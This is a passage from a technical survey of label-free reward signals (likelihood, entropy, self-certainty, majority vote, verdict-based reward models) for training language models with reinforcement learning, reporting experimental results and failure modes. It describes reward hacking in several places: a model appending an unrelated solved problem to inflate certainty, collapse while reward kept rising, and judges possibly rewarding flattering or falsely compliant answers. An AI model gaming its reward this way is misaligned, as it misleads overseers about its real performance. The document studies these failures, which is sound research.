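Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. They explain that it can help, even though it can't create information, because a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract. Computing the likelihood of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so a model may rarely write the answers it would score highest. If those answers are also good, sharpening makes them easier to obtain.

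The researchers first tested the likelihood score without training. Models wrote 50 answers to each question, and the one with the highest log-likelihood was used as the final answer. This beat a single random answer for every combination of model and task, and it often beat greedy decoding too. Accuracy usually stopped rising after 10 or 20 samples. In some cases it fell, either because the model was poor at the task or because the most probable answers were short and skipped the reasoning.

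They then fine-tuned two models, each on its own most probable answers out of 50. Compared with greedy decoding before training, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on grade-school mathematics. These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise accuracy from 40% to about 48%. Mistral-7B gained 9% on MATH, with an uncertainty of more than 5 points. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

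Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on methods that learn only from the starting model's samples. In the worst case, the number of samples these methods need grows with the average of 1/P, where P is the probability of the most probable answer. They need far more samples if that answer turns up once in a thousand attempts than if it turns up once in five.

### Confidence and entropy as rewards

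A likelihood uses only the probability of the token that the model wrote. Two related rewards use the whole next-token distribution. One is the negative of its entropy, averaged over the answer, which is high when the model is nearly certain of each next token. The other is self-certainty:

average over positions of KL(U, P),

where P is the next-token distribution and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

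In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with correct answers. On a programming test, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, but fell to 8.5% after training with correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that accuracy rose with confidence under an entropy reward, and that random rewards did worse.

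Some of these gains have little to do with reasoning. In the same study by Zhao and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on grade-school problems. It initially wrote repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts, so much of the improvement must come from learning to answer in a usable form. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute the early gains mainly to better instruction following. They found little benefit for models already tuned to follow instructions.

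In their experiments, accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level, though one mathematics model kept improving. As entropy fell, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward, performance stayed close to its peak over two passes through the training data, while an entropy reward led to a steady decline.

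Longer runs suggest that this stability doesn't last. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with five rewards that need no correct answers. They tuned each one separately and still saw different kinds of failure:

| Reward | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability per token | Answers became repetitive |
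| Negative entropy | Answers became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Agreement with the majority answer | Accuracy declined slowly |

The last reward is 1 if an answer's final result matches the most common result among the samples, and 0 otherwise. It approximates a likelihood summed over every solution with the same result, so different wordings don't compete with each other. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training with this reward collapsed after about 1,000 updates, with accuracy falling while the reward kept rising.

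They also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the average log-probability as the reward. This changed whether the greedy answer was correct for only three of them. For the other 22, training just made the model more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. Surprisingly, training on any of six problems where the highest-scoring answers were mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Apparently, training the model to favor its high-scoring answers on one problem can make it do the same on others, where those answers are more often right.

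The sharpening formula doesn't cover every failure in the table, because a reward other than the total log-likelihood can change the order of the answers. Take the earlier answers of 10 tokens averaging −0.5 and 40 tokens averaging −0.3, with totals of −5 and −12. The shorter one starts with a lead of 7. If the reward is the average and β is 0.01, the longer one gains 0.2/0.01 = 20 on the shorter one and overtakes it. When Zhao and colleagues trained models with each reward, the total log-likelihood made answers rapidly shorter, the average made them too long, and accuracy suffered in both runs.

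Keeping the scorer fixed caused another problem. When the starting model computed self-certainty throughout training, the model being trained learned after about 100 updates to append an unrelated, already solved problem to its answer. This easy extra text raised the average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer was updated along with the model.

### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

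He and colleagues found that runs on up to 128 problems were stable, while runs on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. This is surprising because one would expect a larger training set to make training safer.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model of majority-vote rewards. Each problem has two possible answers. Some parameters affect only one problem, while a shared parameter pushes every problem towards the same answer, like a general habit of saying "yes". With N problems, each problem-specific parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives signal from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows the problem-specific learning but not the shared drift.

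With three votes per problem, a small drift in one direction grows while the favoured answers have probabilities below about 79% and shrinks once they are above that. If individual learning is slow, the problems stay undecided for longer and the drift has more time to take over. In simulations, collapse began when λ²NG exceeded about 2.6, where λ is the strength of the shared parameter, N is the number of problems, and G is larger for less confident models. If the favoured answers start at 62%, G is about 0.51, so with λ = 0.1 collapse begins above roughly 500 problems. Doubling λ lowers that limit to about 130.

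Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

### What preference data add

An implicit reward is also computed from probabilities, but the ratio it uses reflects the judges' preferences. Suppose preference training changed the probabilities of three answers from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. As shown earlier, reinforcement learning with the implicit reward and the same β leads to exactly the second set of probabilities.

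The second answer has overtaken the first, which cannot happen when the reward is the starting model's log-likelihood. Halving the penalty squares the ratios of new to old probabilities (0.5, 2 and 1), so the best model's probabilities become about 0.10, 0.83 and 0.07. This is also a kind of sharpening, but it exaggerates the change that the judges' choices produced. Whether the result is better depends on how well the implicit reward generalises beyond its training pairs.

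### Good rankings but small gains

Verdict-token rewards can also contain information from judges, and they often rank answers well. *RRC* tested whether this advantage survives in reinforcement learning. It trained scalar-head and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preference pairs. The generative models wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and were also trained on people's written explanations, which were not used to train the scalar-head models.

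A generative reward model with 3 billion parameters was clearly better than a scalar-head model of the same size on two ranking benchmarks. The researchers then used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with GRPO. The generative model's reward was the probability it assigned to the verdict that a new answer was better than the chatbot's own greedy answer. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.4% using the generative reward and 30.5% using the scalar head. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the win rates were 35.8% and 33.2%.

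*RRC* gives two reasons why so little of the advantage remained. Verdict probabilities end up near 0 or 1 after reasoning, and they measure the model's confidence in its judgement, not how much better the answer is. In a related model that judged one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Most differences between rewards are then either very small or very large, as in the four-answer example at the start of this section.

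The proposed solution uses only the verdicts, not their probabilities. In self-competitive ranking, the reward model compares all sampled answers to a prompt with one another, and each answer's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. In anchor-guided ranking, the reward model compares each answer with anchors, a fixed set of answers that a reference model wrote beforehand. Either version can repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. If the verdicts form a cycle, the self-competitive version can accept the clearest comparisons first and discard those that would complete a cycle.

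These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for chatbots that reason before they answer:

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Scalar head | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Verdict probability without reasoning | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| Wins against other samples | 36.4% | 38.7% |
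| Wins against anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Wins against other samples, 8 votes | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 37.5% | 41.3% |

The main reported improvement, from 35.8% to 41.3%, includes the effect of the eight votes. Without them, ranking adds 2.9 to 3.6 points with the larger reward model and 4.4 to 5.0 with the smaller one. Results were similar for a second chatbot, built on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 30.9% with the verdict probability and 33.2% and 34.5% with the two kinds of ranking.

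The best ranking reward raised the chatbot's score on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, only slightly, from 55.4% before reinforcement learning to 57.3%. The better verdict-probability reward lowered it to 52.9%, and this 2.5-point drop accounts for more than half of the 4.4-point gap between the two rewards.

To test whether ranking works better only because it makes more comparisons, the researchers gave the verdict-probability method the same number of queries, using the smaller reward model. Averaging the probabilities gave 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and majority voting gave 32.8%, both still well below the ranking rewards. Averaging should have produced a more finely graded score, so saturated probabilities may explain only part of the gap. Comparing each answer with several different ones probably matters too, since an answer that easily beats a weak opponent may lose to a better one.

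*RRC* argues that the number of wins also reflects how much better an answer is, but this is doubtful for self-competitive ranking. If the verdicts contain no cycles, eight answers always receive rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, whether they are nearly identical or very different. These evenly spaced rewards seem better than the badly spaced ones they replace, but they still don't show how far apart the answers are in quality. Anchors preserve more of this information, because two similar answers will usually beat the same anchors. But once every new answer beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and the model can't learn anything more from them.

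The paper presents anchors as a way to reduce computation for large groups. But in the main experiments, scoring eight answers against eight anchors took 64 comparisons per prompt, while scoring the answers against one another took 28. Training with anchors was still faster, taking 10.6 hours instead of 13.2.

### How each score can be over-optimised

The evidence for over-optimisation is much stronger for some scores than for others.

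| Score | What training may favour | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total log-likelihood | Short answers | Measured in training |
| Total log-likelihood | Stock answers | Inferred |
| Average log-likelihood | Long or repetitive answers | Measured in training |
| Ratio of two models' probabilities | Unusual tokens | Inferred |
| Verdict probability | Text that flatters the judge | Inferred |

(Log-probability rewards for a reference answer have a measured failure too, since *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* found that the model's reasoning nearly disappeared when those answers were long.)

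A plain likelihood reward should favor stock answers, because their probability is split among few alternative wordings. The closest measurements come from other rewards. The small Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues trained with an entropy reward ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt. Majority-vote rewards have also led models to give the same answer to every problem.

Ratios are risky as rewards when a token is almost impossible under both models. In the earlier example, a meaningless token's probability rose from 10⁻¹² under the first model to 10⁻⁸ under the second, while a sensible word's rose from 5% to 30%. If we use the ratio as an implicit reward and divide the original penalty by k, each token's weight becomes its probability under the first model times its ratio to the power k. With k = 2, the weights are 0.0001 for the meaningless token and 1.8 for the word. With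 k = 4, they are 10,000 and 65, so the best model would write almost nothing but the meaningless token.

Real training might never reach that point, because a model has to write a token before it can receive a reward for it, and it would hardly ever write one with a probability of 10⁻¹². The risk is more realistic for rare phrases that turn up occasionally among thousands of samples.

The case against verdicts rests on how judges rate fixed answers. Many judges favour text they can easily predict, so training could push a model towards smooth, familiar prose. It could also reward answers for claiming to meet every requirement, if the judge tends to accept such claims. *RRC* can't settle how serious this is because it kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run, so its results don't show what happens when training continues past that point.
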